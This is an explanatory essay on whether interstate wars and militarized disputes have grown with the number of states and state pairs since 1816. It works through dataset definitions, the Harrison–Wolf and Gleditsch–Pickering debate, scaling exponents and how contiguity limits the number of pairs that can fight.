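# The number of states, pairs of states and the frequency of interstate war

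## What is being counted when we count states, pairs and wars?

Interstate war is armed conflict between the forces of two or more sovereign states, unlike civil war, which a government and its opponents fight inside one state. Quantitative studies usually cover wars from 1816 onward. J. David Singer and Melvin Small, who founded the field's best-known data collection, the Correlates of War Project, started their records in that year because they believed that a distinctive international system emerged after the Napoleonic Wars. The number of states has multiplied since then. In *The Frequency of Wars*, Harrison and Wolf (2011) count fewer than 50 in 1870 and more than 180 by the end of the twentieth century, and they link the increase to the breakup of empires and federations.

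Adding states increases the number of pairs that could fight. According to the counting argument, the risk of war rises with the number of pairs because each pair carries its own chance of war. The same reasoning is relevant to a future with many independently capable AI systems, any two of which might come into conflict. Researchers can test the argument against two centuries of records on states, but the result depends heavily on what they count as a state and as a war.

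### From states to pairs

Conflict researchers call a pair of states a dyad. Each of N states can face N − 1 others, which makes N(N − 1) combinations, but that total includes France and Germany once as France–Germany and again as Germany–France. Halving it gives the number of distinct pairs:

N(N − 1)/2

Datasets list each pair of states either once a year or twice, once in each direction. Researchers need the second form to study who started a conflict. Williams, in *Dyadic Models of Conflict*, builds a file covering every pair of states in every year from 1816 to 2014. It has 918,315 rows in the first form and 1,836,630 in the second. Each row is a dyad-year, the usual unit of analysis in the field.

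Now suppose that every pair has the same chance, p, of starting a war in a given year. The expected number of wars in that year is the chance per pair times the number of pairs:

expected wars = p × N(N − 1)/2

If the pairs are also independent of each other, the chance that all of them stay at peace is (1 − p) multiplied by itself once for every pair. The chance of at least one war is whatever remains:

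chance of at least one war = 1 − (1 − p)^(N(N − 1)/2)

Only the second formula needs independence. Expected values add up even when one war makes another more likely.

An increase from 50 states to 187 is less than fourfold, but the number of pairs rises about fourteenfold, from 1,225 to 17,391. If p, the chance that a given pair goes to war in a year, is set at an invented one in 10,000, the expected number of wars rises from 0.12 to 1.74 a year. The chance of at least one war in a year rises only about sevenfold, from about 11.5% to about 82%, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Counting wars is therefore a better test than counting the years with any war, which would understate the growth.

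Real pairs differ in their value of p, but the first formula still holds if p is the average across all pairs. The counting argument then requires that average to stay constant as states join, so that the new pairs are about as dangerous as the old ones. Harrison and Wolf make the same split when they treat the number of conflicting pairs as the number of possible pairs multiplied by the rate of conflict per pair. That equation is true of any record by arithmetic. The empirical claim is that the rate stays constant as the number of possible pairs grows.

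### Three benchmarks

The result of a test can be stated as a scaling exponent, the b in "the number of wars grows as N to the power b". The table applies three values of b to the growth in N from 50 to 187 states.

| Exponent | Wars grow with | Wars multiply by | Average chance per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing (no growth) | 1 | falls to about a fourteenth |
| 1 | the number of states | 3.7 | falls to about a quarter |
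| 2 | the number of pairs | about 14 | stays the same |

We would expect an exponent of 1 if each state had a roughly fixed number of possible opponents, such as its neighbours, no matter how many states existed elsewhere. An exponent of 0 would fit a world in which a few powerful states did most of the fighting and additional states did not change how often wars occurred.

Values in between are possible. For two periods, b is the logarithm of the factor by which wars increased divided by the logarithm of the factor by which states increased. If wars had doubled while the number of states rose from 50 to 187, b would be about 0.5. This would not show why the number of wars rose, since trade, weapons and forms of government also changed over the same two centuries.

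### What counts as a state

An error in the number of states, N, causes a proportionally larger error in the number of pairs, because pairs grow with the square of N. A list that misses a third of the states in some year misses more than half of the pairs.

The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) counts an entity as a state before 1920 if it had a population above 500,000 and diplomatic missions, at the rank of chargé d'affaires or higher, from both Britain and France. After 1920 it needs membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations, or else the same population and missions from any two major powers. Small and Singer chose Britain and France because they found that most other governments followed those two. They required a mission, and not just recognition, because a government might recognise a new state and then send nobody for years,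 as European powers did with most of the newly independent Latin American states in the 1820s.

The project also decided some cases individually. It leaves out India between the world wars because India, though a member of the League of Nations, did not control its own foreign policy. It includes Nepal because almost all observers considered it independent, though for a time no major power recognized it.

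*A revised list of independent states since the congress of Vienna* (Gleditsch and Ward 1999) provides the main alternative. According to the summary in *Wars are becoming less frequent* (Gleditsch and Pickering 2014), a state on this list must have a relatively autonomous administration over some territory, be regarded as a distinct entity by local actors or the state on which it depends, and have a population above 250,000. Recognition by Britain or France carries no special weight.

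This is why the two lists differ most in the nineteenth century, when the Correlates of War list is substantially shorter. No one colonised China, Iran or Japan, yet each first appears on that list at what Gleditsch and Pickering call a seemingly arbitrary point, often just before a war with European powers. Latin American states appear many years after they became independent from Spain.

When states are missing from the list, their wars can be missing from the war record too. Chile fought the Peruvian-Bolivian Confederation from 1836 to 1839, but the Correlates of War list includes Chile and Peru only from the end of the conflict, and Bolivia only from nine years later, so the war does not appear among the project's interstate wars. Gleditsch (2004), in *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002*, used the newer list to revise the war record, adding wars of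 this kind and missing participants in wars already recorded. Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, made a smaller change. She kept the Correlates of War population rule but accepted a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France as a form of recognition, which also lengthens the list.

These omissions bias the scaling exponent b in opposite directions. Leaving out early states exaggerates the later growth in the number of states, which lowers b, while leaving out early wars exaggerates the growth in the number of wars, which raises b. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

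In recent decades, very small states complicate the count. Palau, with barely 20,000 people, entered the Correlates of War list by joining the United Nations. In the formula, the 187th state adds 186 pairs regardless of its population. The data file of the *Gleditsch and Ward list of independent states* marks microstates with fewer than 250,000 people, so researchers can include or exclude them.

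### What counts as a war

The conventional threshold for a war is 1,000 deaths. Sarkees, in *The COW Typology of War*, defines war as sustained combat between organised armed forces with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. The Correlates of War (COW) project adds together the deaths of all participating states. It counts only military personnel, including those who die of wounds or of disease in the war theatre. A state qualifies as a participant if it loses 100 people or commits 1,000 troops to active combat.

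The death figures are less exact than the threshold suggests. Sarkees notes that one source may give two or three times as many deaths as another, and that governments have reasons to distort the numbers. When only a combined total of dead and wounded exists, the coders assume three wounded for every death. A conflict that killed about a thousand soldiers could therefore be counted as a war or left out.

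The count also depends on whether a researcher includes wars that begin in a year (onsets) or wars under way in it. The Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay ran from June 1932 to June 1935, so it counts as one onset but as a war in progress in four calendar years. The p in the formula is a chance of starting to fight, so onsets are the right thing to count. A count of ongoing wars also depends on how long wars last.

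Even the number of onsets depends on how coders treat pauses in fighting. They count the Chaco War as one war despite a three-week truce arranged by the League of Nations. If more than a year passes without 1,000 battle deaths, they code the war as over and count any later fighting between the same states as a new war.

### Disputes short of war

Interstate wars are rare. Gleditsch and Pickering find that very few years since 1816 have had more than three in progress, and many have had none. This leaves few cases for statistical analysis, so much of the research instead uses militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The main source of data on these disputes is the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014.

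Each dispute has a hostility level from 1 to 5. The examples below come from *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller 2023), which describes a separate dataset that uses the same five levels.

| Level | Label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No militarized action | a state that is a target and does not respond with force |
| 2 | Threat to use force | threat to blockade, to occupy territory or to declare war |
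| 3 | Display of force | show of force, alert, mobilization, border violation |
| 4 | Use of force | blockade, seizure, attack, clash, declaration of war |
| 5 | War | war battle |

Gibler and Miller warn against reading the numbered levels as a scale of increasing severity. A declaration of war and the seizure of a boat are both level 4. A dispute can also reach level 5 without any single incident at that level, because repeated uses of force can add up to a war.

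Level 4 is especially broad and includes about two-thirds of all disputes. Gleditsch and Pickering report that only 313 of the 1,553 disputes at this level involved any recorded deaths. In one level 4 dispute, in May 1997, Canada seized four American fishing boats after talks on salmon quotas broke down. The captains paid a fine and got their boats back. A rise in disputes is therefore weak evidence of a rise in war. Harrison and Wolf see wars becoming more frequent, Gleditsch and Pickering see the opposite, and much of their disagreement is about whether disputes are good evidence of war.

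Gibler, Miller and Little also question individual cases. In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, they recommend removing 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total, because they think these fail the project's own criteria. For 19 of them, they could find no source that supported the original entry. The project has also made corrections, including changes to 74 disputes in a 2007 update after it reviewed nearly 150 reports from other scholars. It attributed most of the remaining reports to misread coding rules.

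### One war or many pairs

Strictly, the formula for expected wars gives the expected number of pairs of states that go to war. This equals the expected number of wars only when each war has a single state on each side. A war of three states against two has six pairs of opponents, and a war of ten against ten has a hundred, but a historian would count each as one war.

Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*, find that 84.6% of disputes have one state on each side. The other 377 yield between 2 and 144 pairs each, so counting pairs instead of disputes changes the totals considerably. For 1993 to 2001, the Correlates of War Project records about 300 disputes but more than 500 disputing pairs.

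Two states can be on opposite sides of a war without fighting each other, as Finland and the United States were in the Second World War. Maoz and colleagues therefore list every possible pair in a dispute and keep only those in which one state took at least one militarized action against the other.

Both ways of counting distort the picture. If each dispute counts once, the First World War has the same weight as a quarrel over fishing. Gleditsch and Pickering point out that the two world wars count as two disputes, while the Spratly Islands, a tiny archipelago in the South China Sea, account for twelve. Counting each pair instead gives large coalitions most of the weight. The number of warring pairs can then rise because more states join the same wars, even if wars break out no more often. That would push the exponent towards 2 for a reason that is not part of the counting argument.

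### Relevant pairs and national power

Many of the 17,391 pairs among 187 states join small countries on different continents, such as Bolivia and Nepal. Researchers often set these aside and study only politically relevant pairs, in which the two states are contiguous or at least one is a major power. How well this filter identifies the pairs that might fight has to be tested. Definitions of contiguity also vary, and Williams uses the widest, which includes states separated by less than 400 miles of water.

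The usual measure of a state's power is the Composite Index of National Capabilities. It averages the state's shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population, so a score of 0.10 means that these shares average 10%.

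## Have armed conflicts multiplied along with the number of states?

Recorded disputes between states have become about six times as frequent since the late nineteenth century, but interstate wars have not become more frequent. The evidence for both comes mainly from an exchange in the *Economic History Review* between two economists, Harrison and Wolf, and two conflict researchers, Gleditsch and Pickering. The economists set out to explain a rise in conflict, and their critics denied that war had increased.

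### A sixfold rise in disputes

Harrison and Wolf counted the pairs of states in conflict in each year from 1870 to 2001. They included every dispute that reached at least a display of force, so the count covers border closures and warship deployments as well as wars. The number of pairs rose by about 2% a year. It peaked in both world wars and dropped between them, but after 1945 it returned to the path it had followed before 1914.

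The table compares averages from a June 2011 University of Warwick press release, *Wars steadily increase for over a century*, with those in the part of the paper about which states started conflicts. The paper's averages are higher in every period, but both columns rise about sixfold.

| Period | Pairs in conflict per year (press release) | Conflicts per year (paper) |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 6 | 7.8 |
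| World wars and the years between | 17 | 18.9 |
| Cold War | 31 | 38.3 |
| 1990s | 36 | 45.8 |

Conflict also persists from year to year. About half of one year's level carries over into the next, and once Harrison and Wolf allow for this, the yearly trend falls to about 1%. The rise itself is no smaller. Their equation for the logarithm of the number of pairs has a yearly increase of 0.0094 and a carry-over of 0.534, which together give long-run growth of

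0.0094 / (1 − 0.534) ≈ 0.020

or 2% a year.

Removing conflicts that involve the United States, the explanation audiences most often asked Harrison and Wolf about, leaves the upward trend almost unchanged. The country's share of the yearly count of pairs in conflict was 9.3% up to 1945 and about 11% afterwards. Others suspected that large coalitions inflate the count by including countries that do no fighting. Harrison and Wolf respond by citing the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, who found that the average distance between countries at war fell from more than 5,000 kilometres in the 1950s to less than 2,500 in the 1990s. This evidence is only indirect, because a nearby country can also join a coalition without fighting.

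### More pairs or more conflict per pair?

The number of possible pairs of countries grew about sixteenfold over the same period, from 1,081 in 1870, when there were 47 countries, to 17,391 in 2001, when there were 187. Harrison concluded in an article for the Hoover Institution that "more pairs of countries have clashed because there have been more pairs."

Armed conflicts multiplied along with the number of states only in the later part of the record. For roughly the first 80 years, until about 1950, the number of countries changed little, and disputes became more frequent because the rate of conflict per pair tended to rise, though it fluctuated widely. Over the next half century that rate fell back to its level in the 1870s or below, but disputes still became more frequent because the number of countries, and therefore of pairs, grew greatly.

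The long-run trend in disputes was about the same before 1914 and after 1945, which fits poorly with the counting argument. If the number of pairs had driven conflict throughout, disputes should have grown slowly before 1950 and much faster afterwards.

The period averages allow a rough comparison with the three benchmarks for the scaling exponent, assuming the number of states stayed near 47 until 1914. Starting from 6 pairs in conflict a year, growth in proportion to the number of states would have produced about 24 a year in the 1990s, and a constant rate per pair would have produced about 97. The actual figure was 36, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3 and a fall in the yearly rate per pair from roughly 0.55% to 0.21%.

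Harrison and Wolf find a higher exponent, 1.60. They use a regression to estimate how the number of pairs in conflict changes with the number of countries, holding fixed the countries' average openness to trade and average level of democracy. All the variables are in logarithms, so the coefficient on the number of countries is a scaling exponent. Their published t-statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to just under 2, which narrowly excludes growth in proportion to the number of pairs. A 2009 version of the paper, which used a different data source, had a similar exponent of 1.57, but its interval was wide enough to include both 1 and 2.

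We should not treat the exponent of 1.6 as a constant. Harrison and Wolf's equation failed a standard test they ran for curvature and interactions between variables. They suspect that trade, democracy and the number of countries affect one another. A single exponent also averages over a period when conflict rose with few new states and another when new states appeared while the rate of conflict per pair fell.

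Harrison and Wolf think a lower rate of conflict per pair of states offers false comfort. They argue that all countries share one planet, and that the absolute number of conflicts in recent years was similar to that of the First World War, though the fighting was far less intense. Gleditsch and Pickering answer that anyone who counts pairs in conflict should compare them with the number of pairs that exist. The total probably matters more to people living with the risk of war. But the argument that more pairs mean more conflicts depends on a constant rate per pair, and that rate changed after 1950.

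### Wars did not follow disputes

Gleditsch and Pickering looked for the same rise in data on wars. They counted the interstate wars in progress each year from 1816 to 2010, using the Expanded War Dataset, an updated form of Gleditsch's revised list. They found none from 2004 to 2010, but the data end more than a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They then regressed the number of wars on the year and on the number of states.

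| Shape of the time trend | Coefficient on year | On year squared | On number of states | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.003 | not included | −0.001 | 2% |
| Curve | 1.235 | −0.00033 | 0.038 | 14.5% |

A straight line fitted to the number of wars slopes downward, but neither coefficient is statistically significant and the equation explains almost none of the variation. This is weak support for a paper titled *Wars are becoming less frequent*, and no support for an increase.

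A curve fits the frequency of wars better than a straight line. Gleditsch and Pickering describe wars becoming more frequent until the second half of the nineteenth century, then less frequent, with a smaller peak around decolonisation in the 1960s and an unprecedented low after the Cold War. A smoothed line fitted without assuming a particular shape follows much the same path. The case for a decline therefore depends on the starting date, and is strongest for recent decades.

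The coefficient on the number of states changes from slightly negative to positive when the time trend is allowed to curve, and it reportedly becomes significant with a cubic trend. At face value, a coefficient of 0.038 means that 140 additional states are associated with about five more wars in progress at any time. Yet very few years in the record have more than three, so the falling part of the time trend must cancel most of those extra wars. Because the number of states and the calendar year rose together for much of the period, a regression on a single world history can barely separate their effects, and the estimate for one depends on the shape assumed for the other.

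This is also not a direct test of the counting argument, because Gleditsch and Pickering used the number of states instead of the number of pairs, and counted wars in progress instead of onsets. Still, if the number of wars shows no upward trend while pairs multiply many times over, the average risk per pair must have fallen steeply, and the exponent would be close to 0. Vasquez, who examined the probability of interstate war from 1816 to 1992, describes the same pattern after 1945, when the independence of former colonies greatly increased the number of states but the number of interstate wars seemed to remain about the same.

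Other counts do not show a rise either. Gleditsch and Pickering find that the number of states taking part in interstate wars declined over the twentieth century. They also find fewer crises in the later decades of the Interstate Crisis Behavior data, which cover confrontations with a heightened chance of military hostilities from 1918 to 2007. This makes it less likely that near-misses have replaced wars.

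Harrison and Wolf acknowledged in their original paper that the number of wars was flat or falling. In their reply, they also accepted that "conflict" or "dispute" would have been more precise than "war", and that they should have given more thought to other datasets. They did not withdraw the finding that disputes had increased.

### How warlike are the disputes?

Most of the disputes fell well short of war. Harrison and Wolf count 569 displays of force, 1,553 uses of force and 107 events that reached the level of war, so wars make up about 5% of the total.

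Gleditsch and Pickering argue that many of the remaining disputes had little potential to become wars. Besides the figure of 313 uses of force with recorded deaths, they cite an estimate that about 7% of all disputes between 1945 and 2001 were encounters between coastguards and fishing vessels, with no linked demand from the vessel's home state. By another estimate, about a quarter of disputes between democracies were over fishing. In one case classified as a display of force, Mozambique condemned Swaziland for a border violation, and Swaziland then promised better relations.

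Harrison and Wolf reply that recorded deaths are a poor measure of how serious a conflict is. The German occupation of Czechoslovakia and the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states both appear as uses of force with no recorded deaths. In 844 of the 1,553 uses of force, the other state took action in return.

They also searched the written summaries of disputes from 1992 to 2001:

| Words in the summary | Uses of force (164) | Displays of force (119) |
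|---|---|---|
| "fish" or "boat" | 49 | 9 |
| "border" | 74 | 58 |
| "troop", "soldier", "forces", "attack", "bomb", "shot" or "kill" | 109 | 67 |

The search shows that fishing disputes are a minority, but it is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the others were. The word "border" also appears in the summary of the Mozambique–Swaziland dispute, and "troop" could refer to a patrol as easily as to an invasion. The count of reciprocal actions is limited in a similar way, because a response may be only an alert.

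The underlying disagreement is about what minor disputes can tell us about war. Harrison and Wolf see conflict as a continuum. Because wars are rare, they think the more frequent minor disputes may reveal regularities that wars alone cannot. Gleditsch and Pickering think wars differ in kind from minor disputes. Even if conflict is a continuum, the number of disputes is a useful guide to the number of wars over time only if a fairly steady share of disputes become wars. Harrison and Wolf confirm that this share fell over the twentieth century, so we cannot infer a rise in war from a rise in disputes.

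The critics also object to how coders group incidents. Coders combine incidents into one dispute if they concern the same issue, happen in the same place and fall within six months of each other. Once a dispute becomes a war, coders stop counting new events separately. A severe conflict can therefore count as fewer disputes than a string of minor quarrels.

Harrison and Wolf point out that their series nevertheless peaks in both world wars. The data contain at least 30 disputes related to the Second World War besides the war itself, which alone contributes 155 pairs by their tally. The series therefore does capture large wars. However, many of those pairs result from the size of the alliances, and they acknowledge that not every country in the tally fought every other.

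### What the older records leave out

A rise in disputes could also come from gaps in the early data. The Correlates of War Project records disputes only between states on its own list, which omits many independent states in the nineteenth century. Gleditsch and Pickering attribute much of the apparent increase in interstate wars over that century to this omission, which led the project to classify early wars as something other than interstate. They cannot make the same correction for disputes, because no one has compiled a comparable record of disputes involving the missing states.

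Harrison and Wolf accept that this bias exists, but answer that it was already shrinking by the 1870s, when their series begins, and that they still find an upward trend in uses of force and wars when they drop 1870 to 1914. This is their best reply on the quality of the data, since most of the missing states are from before 1914. But it leaves them with a shorter period, in which most of the growth in the number of states came after 1945.

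The state list leaves gaps in the data, and Gleditsch and Pickering suspect that researchers also miss more minor disputes the further back they look. Many recent entries are so obscure that information about them is hard to find, and an equally small fishing dispute in 1880 may have left no trace that a coder could find. They also note that the dispute data are among the few sources that do not show conflict declining after the Cold War. They concede that the bias is hard to measure and that minor disputes may really have become more common.

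Harrison and Wolf find it plausible that coders missed minor disputes in the early period, but say that their data contradict this. If coders had missed them, low-level disputes should make up a smaller share of the early record, but their share is larger in the late nineteenth century than in the 1990s.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because a dispute's level on the scale is not a good guide to how likely anyone was to record it. The share compares threats and displays of force with uses of force and wars, but a bloodless boat seizure counts as a use of force. If coders missed such seizures as often as they missed threats and displays, the share would look normal even though the total was far too low.

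The scaling exponent depends on how many early conflicts are missing from the data. If the data contain only two-thirds of the pairs in conflict before 1914, the true average was 9 a year instead of 6, and the rise to 36 was fourfold, the same as the rise in the number of states. The exponent would then drop from 1.3 to 1. If half the pairs were missing, it would be about 0.8. These omission rates are hypothetical, but a moderate undercount would be enough to remove any sign that disputes grew faster than the number of states.

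Later corrections to the dispute data add to the uncertainty. Those by Gibler and colleagues affect more than 72% of version 4.01. Harrison and Wolf used the earlier version 3.1, and the corrections could flatten or steepen their trend, depending on how the changes are distributed across the decades. Harrison and Wolf have made their yearly series public, so others can test different starting dates, but reanalysing it cannot recover disputes that nobody recorded.

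### What would one more country add?

In their reply, Harrison and Wolf use a simple calculation to show how a new state could raise the number of conflicts even when the risk for any given pair is low. From 1992 to 2001 there were on average 187 countries, of which 92 were not democracies, and about 38 pairs a year were in conflict. They assume that democracies do not fight each other, so they divide the 38 conflicts among the 12,926 pairs with at least one non-democracy. This gives each of those pairs a yearly chance of conflict of about 0.3%.

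A new non-democracy forms one of these pairs with every existing country. If all 187 pairs carry the same independent risk, its chance of at least one conflict in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^187 ≈ 43%

A new democracy has only the 92 non-democracies to worry about:

1 − (1 − 0.003)^92 ≈ 24%

Over ten years, the chances rise to 99.6% and 94%.

The arithmetic is correct, but "conflict" here includes displays of force. If about one in twenty conflicts were a war, as in the dataset as a whole, the new non-democracy's yearly chance of war would be roughly 3% rather than 43%. Even that may be too high for the 1990s, because wars had become a smaller share of conflicts by then.

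The risk of conflict actually varies widely between pairs of countries. Harrison and Wolf cite an estimate by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig that pairs less than 1,000 kilometres apart had a 4.5% chance of conflict in 2000, which is about fifteen times the rate in the calculation. Some states also start many more conflicts than others. Of 3,168 conflicts since 1870, Russia or the Soviet Union started 219, the United States 161, China 151, the United Kingdom 119, Iran 112 and Germany 102. These six started 27% of the total. The half of countries with the smallest economies started only a quarter.

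Unequal risk does not by itself invalidate the 43% figure. If five hostile neighbours each had an 11% chance of conflict with the new country and the other 182 countries posed no threat, the expected number of conflicts would be the same, and the chance of at least one would be about 45%. The figure does depend on the new country facing the same total risk as an average country of its type.

This calculation describes an average new state, and the risk for a particular one will often be different. If a new non-democracy has a small economy and gets into half as many conflicts as the average, its yearly chance of conflict falls from 43% to about 24%. Location can matter even more. At 4.5% per pair, a new state with ten countries within 1,000 kilometres would have a 37% chance of conflict with at least one of them, compared with only 9% if there were two.

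The assumption of independence is also doubtful, as Harrison and Wolf recognise. If a new country always entered conflicts two at a time, for example by joining an ally against two opponents, the expected number of conflicts could stay the same while the chance of any conflict in a given year fell from 43% to about 24%. States born in conflict may face a higher risk in their first years, which would raise that chance.

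The ten-year figures are less reliable, because they assume that each year is independent of the others. If half of all new non-democracies faced an 86% yearly chance of conflict and the other half faced none, the average would still be 43% a year, but only about half of them would see a conflict within a decade, instead of nearly all.

A new state can also take part in conflicts without adding to the world's total, since it might fight a neighbour that would otherwise have fought someone else. The calculation excludes this possibility by holding the risk of every existing pair fixed, so that total conflict grows in proportion to the number of pairs. On that assumption, a country of average risk adds about 0.41 conflicts a year to the 38 already under way. If total conflict instead grew as the number of states raised to the power of 1.6, the country would add about 0.33, and with an exponent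 of 1.3 it would add about 0.26. If the total did not depend on the number of states, as the record of wars comes close to suggesting, the country would add nothing to it, even if it fought.

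## Which pairs of states have a real chance of fighting?

A state is most likely to fight its neighbours or one of the few powers that can send forces a long way. Bolivia and Nepal count as a pair, but neither could easily get an army to the other. The more such pairs there are, the more the counting argument overstates how quickly the danger of war grows as new states appear.

### Distance and the means to fight

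Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who collected statistics on wars, did pioneering work on the length of borders, according to Pickering (2012) in *Proximity, maps and conflict*. The work appeared in 1960 and 1961, after Richardson's death. He also observed that murderers tend to know their victims, and writers on distance and war still cite findings of this kind. *The Boundary Dataset* later measured shared land borders from 1816 onward, on the reasoning that a longer border gives two states more opportunity to interact.

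In 1962, the economist Kenneth Boulding described the effect of distance as a "loss of strength gradient". A state is strongest at home and grows weaker the farther away it fights. Suppose that strength falls by 1 for every 1,000 kilometres. A state with a strength of 10 at home could overpower a state with a strength of 4 on the weaker state's soil from almost 6,000 kilometres away. If two states each had a strength of 4 and were 3,000 kilometres apart, each would have a strength of only 1 when attacking the other, and little hope of winning. Distance therefore protects weak states from each other much better than from a great power.

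The distance between two capitals can be a poor measure of how close two states are. Pickering gives the example of the Mexican-American War of 1846, in which the capitals were about 3,000 kilometres apart although the countries shared a long land border. Most of the studies below avoid this problem because they record only whether two states are neighbours.

### Bremer's dangerous pairs

In *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), Bremer compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 to find out which kinds were most likely to go to war with each other. Theory and earlier evidence suggested that war is more likely between two states that are close together, about equally powerful, major powers, allied, undemocratic, economically advanced and highly militarized. Individually, these seven conditions generally had the expected association with war. When Bremer analysed them together, several changed in relative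 importance and some had the opposite association.

Ray (2005) sets out Bremer's three rankings in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*. In the table, a plus sign means the condition made war more likely, and a minus sign means it made war less likely.

| Rank | Each condition alone | All conditions together | Revised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closeness (+) | Closeness (+) | Closeness (+) |
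| 2 | Major power in the pair (+) | Democracy (−) | Alliance (−) |
| 3 | Alliance (+) | Advanced economy (−) | Advanced economy (−) |
| 4 | Militarization (+) | Major power in the pair (+) | Democracy (−) |
| 5 | Democracy (−) | Large power gap (−) | Large power gap (−) |
| 6 | Advanced economy (+) | Alliance (not significant) | Major power in the pair (+) |
| 7 | Large power gap (−) | Militarization (not significant) | Militarization combined with alliance (+) |

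The first column ranks conditions by the strength of the statistical evidence, and the other two rank them by the proportional change they make to the probability of war. Bremer revised the model because he was surprised that militarization had no apparent effect. He concluded that researchers might have their priorities badly wrong, and that the idealist prescription for peace might be better than the realist one.

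Closeness ranks first in all three columns, while alliances switch from raising the risk of war to lowering it. Bremer argues that neighbours both ally and fight more often than distant states do, so alliances appear to raise the risk until the analysis accounts for closeness. Ray objects that nobody can check this, because Bremer added all the other conditions at once and any of them could have caused the change.

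Closeness may not have the largest effect on war. In a 1993 paper, Bremer added a variable for whether one state dominated the international system. According to Ray, democracy then had a larger effect on war than closeness did, and the presence of a major power no longer had a significant effect. Ray also tabulates selected studies from the following decade. All but one of those that include contiguity find that it makes conflict more likely, though most of them examine disputes rather than wars.

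Bremer's yearly observations of the same pair of states are not independent, because a pair at peace one year will probably be at peace the next. Later researchers came to regard his statistical method as unconventional. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (Buhaug 2005) repeated the analysis with updated data and three other types of model, including a survival model, and found fairly similar results. One exception was the finding that democracies are more peaceful towards all other states, which depended on how Bremer had measured democracy.

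Counting only pairs of neighbouring states slows the growth in the number of pairs, because a typical state's number of neighbours does not keep rising as the number of states grows. Allowing for democracy or wealth does not have this effect. If the share of democracies stays constant, for example, peace between democracies removes a constant share of pairs, and the remainder still grows with the square of the number of states.

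### How much more dangerous are neighbours?

*Decomposing the Relationship Between Contiguity and Militarized Conflict* (Reed and Chiba 2010) gives separate conflict rates for neighbours and other pairs of states. Its data cover 1885 to 2000. Two states are classed as neighbours if they share a land or river border or have less than 400 miles of water between them. Only 20,466 of the 464,953 observations, or 4.4%, are of neighbours.

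A pair of neighbours had a 6.3% chance of starting a militarized dispute in a given year. For other pairs the chance was 0.16%, so the rate for neighbours was about 39 times as high. (The article calls neighbours "97% more likely" to experience conflict, but 97% is the gap between the two rates as a share of the neighbours' rate.)

Reed and Chiba cite the political scientist Paul Hensel, who found that two-thirds of full-scale wars since 1816, and nearly all since 1945, began between neighbours. If neighbours make up 4.4% of pairs and two-thirds of wars begin between them, a neighbouring pair is roughly 40 times as likely as another pair to go to war. Reed and Chiba also mention an estimate of 300 times, but that would require about 93% of wars to be between neighbours, which fits the decades since 1945 better than the whole period since 1816.

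A distant pair of states has less than a one in 600 chance of a new dispute in a given year, but there are so many distant pairs that they account for more than a third of all disputes. Reed and Chiba's rates imply about 1,290 new disputes between neighbours and about 710 between other states.

### How many borders can a map have?

A map has room for far fewer borders than there are pairs of states. To see why, mark a dot inside each state and draw a line between two dots whenever the states share a border. If each state's territory is in one piece, nobody needs to draw two lines that cross. Euler's formula then applies to the drawing, provided that all the dots connect:

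N − E + F = 2

Here N is the number of states, E the number of lines and F the number of regions that the lines enclose, including the one around the outside. With three or more states, each region has at least three lines along its edge, and each line lies along two regions (or twice along the same one). So 3F cannot be larger than 2E, and substituting this into the formula gives

E ≤ 3N − 6

At most, 187 states can share 555 land borders, so no more than 3.2% of their 17,391 pairs can be neighbours. The 47 states of 1870 could share at most 135, or 12.5% of 1,081 pairs. Separate continents and islands reduce the number. Each border involves two states, so the average state has fewer than six land neighbours however many states exist. Each new state raises the maximum number of borders by three, but the 187th state adds 186 pairs.

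Reed and Chiba's data are consistent with this limit. They contain about 4,000 pairs a year, the number that 90 states would form. If 4.4% of those pairs are neighbours, the average state has about four neighbours, even with the generous allowance for water.

The next table applies Reed and Chiba's two rates to both dates. It assumes that every possible land border exists and that neither rate changes.

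| | 47 states | 187 states | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordering pairs | 135 | 555 | 4.1 times |
| Other pairs | 946 | 16,836 | 17.8 times |
| Disputes a year between bordering pairs | 8.5 | 35.0 | 4.1 times |
| Disputes a year between other pairs | 1.5 | 26.9 | 17.8 times |
| All disputes a year | 10.0 | 61.9 | 6.2 times |

The total grows about sixfold, a scaling exponent of 1.3. Disputes grew by almost exactly the same factor between the late nineteenth century and the 1990s. But the two match only at the end points, because constant rates cannot explain the rise in disputes before 1950.

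The calculation shows how a small risk between distant states can raise the exponent above 1. As the number of states grows, distant pairs make up more of the total, and the share of disputes that are between neighbours falls from 85% to 56%.

Nearly all wars after 1945 began between neighbours, at a time when the number of distant pairs was growing fastest, so the chance of war for a distant pair must have become extremely small. If only neighbours fought and their risk stayed constant, the number of wars would have increased about fourfold, with an exponent close to 1. It did not increase that much, which suggests that the risk for neighbouring pairs fell too.

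### Overseas territories and sea borders

The limit of 3N − 6 depends on each state being in one piece. Some states are not: French Guiana gives France land borders with Brazil and Suriname, and Alaska is separated from the rest of the United States. If we count pieces of territory instead of states, T pieces have at most 3T − 6 borders between them. The number of borders still grows roughly with the number of states, as long as the average number of pieces per state does not keep rising.

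A given number of states can form more neighbouring pairs across water than on land. The Correlates of War Project's *Direct Contiguity (v3.2)* has one category for land and river borders and four for states separated by water, with limits of 12, 24, 150 and 400 miles. Ten island states that all lie within 400 miles of one another form 45 neighbouring pairs, whereas ten states on land could share at most 24 borders. If twenty states replaced those ten on the same islands, they would form 190 pairs.

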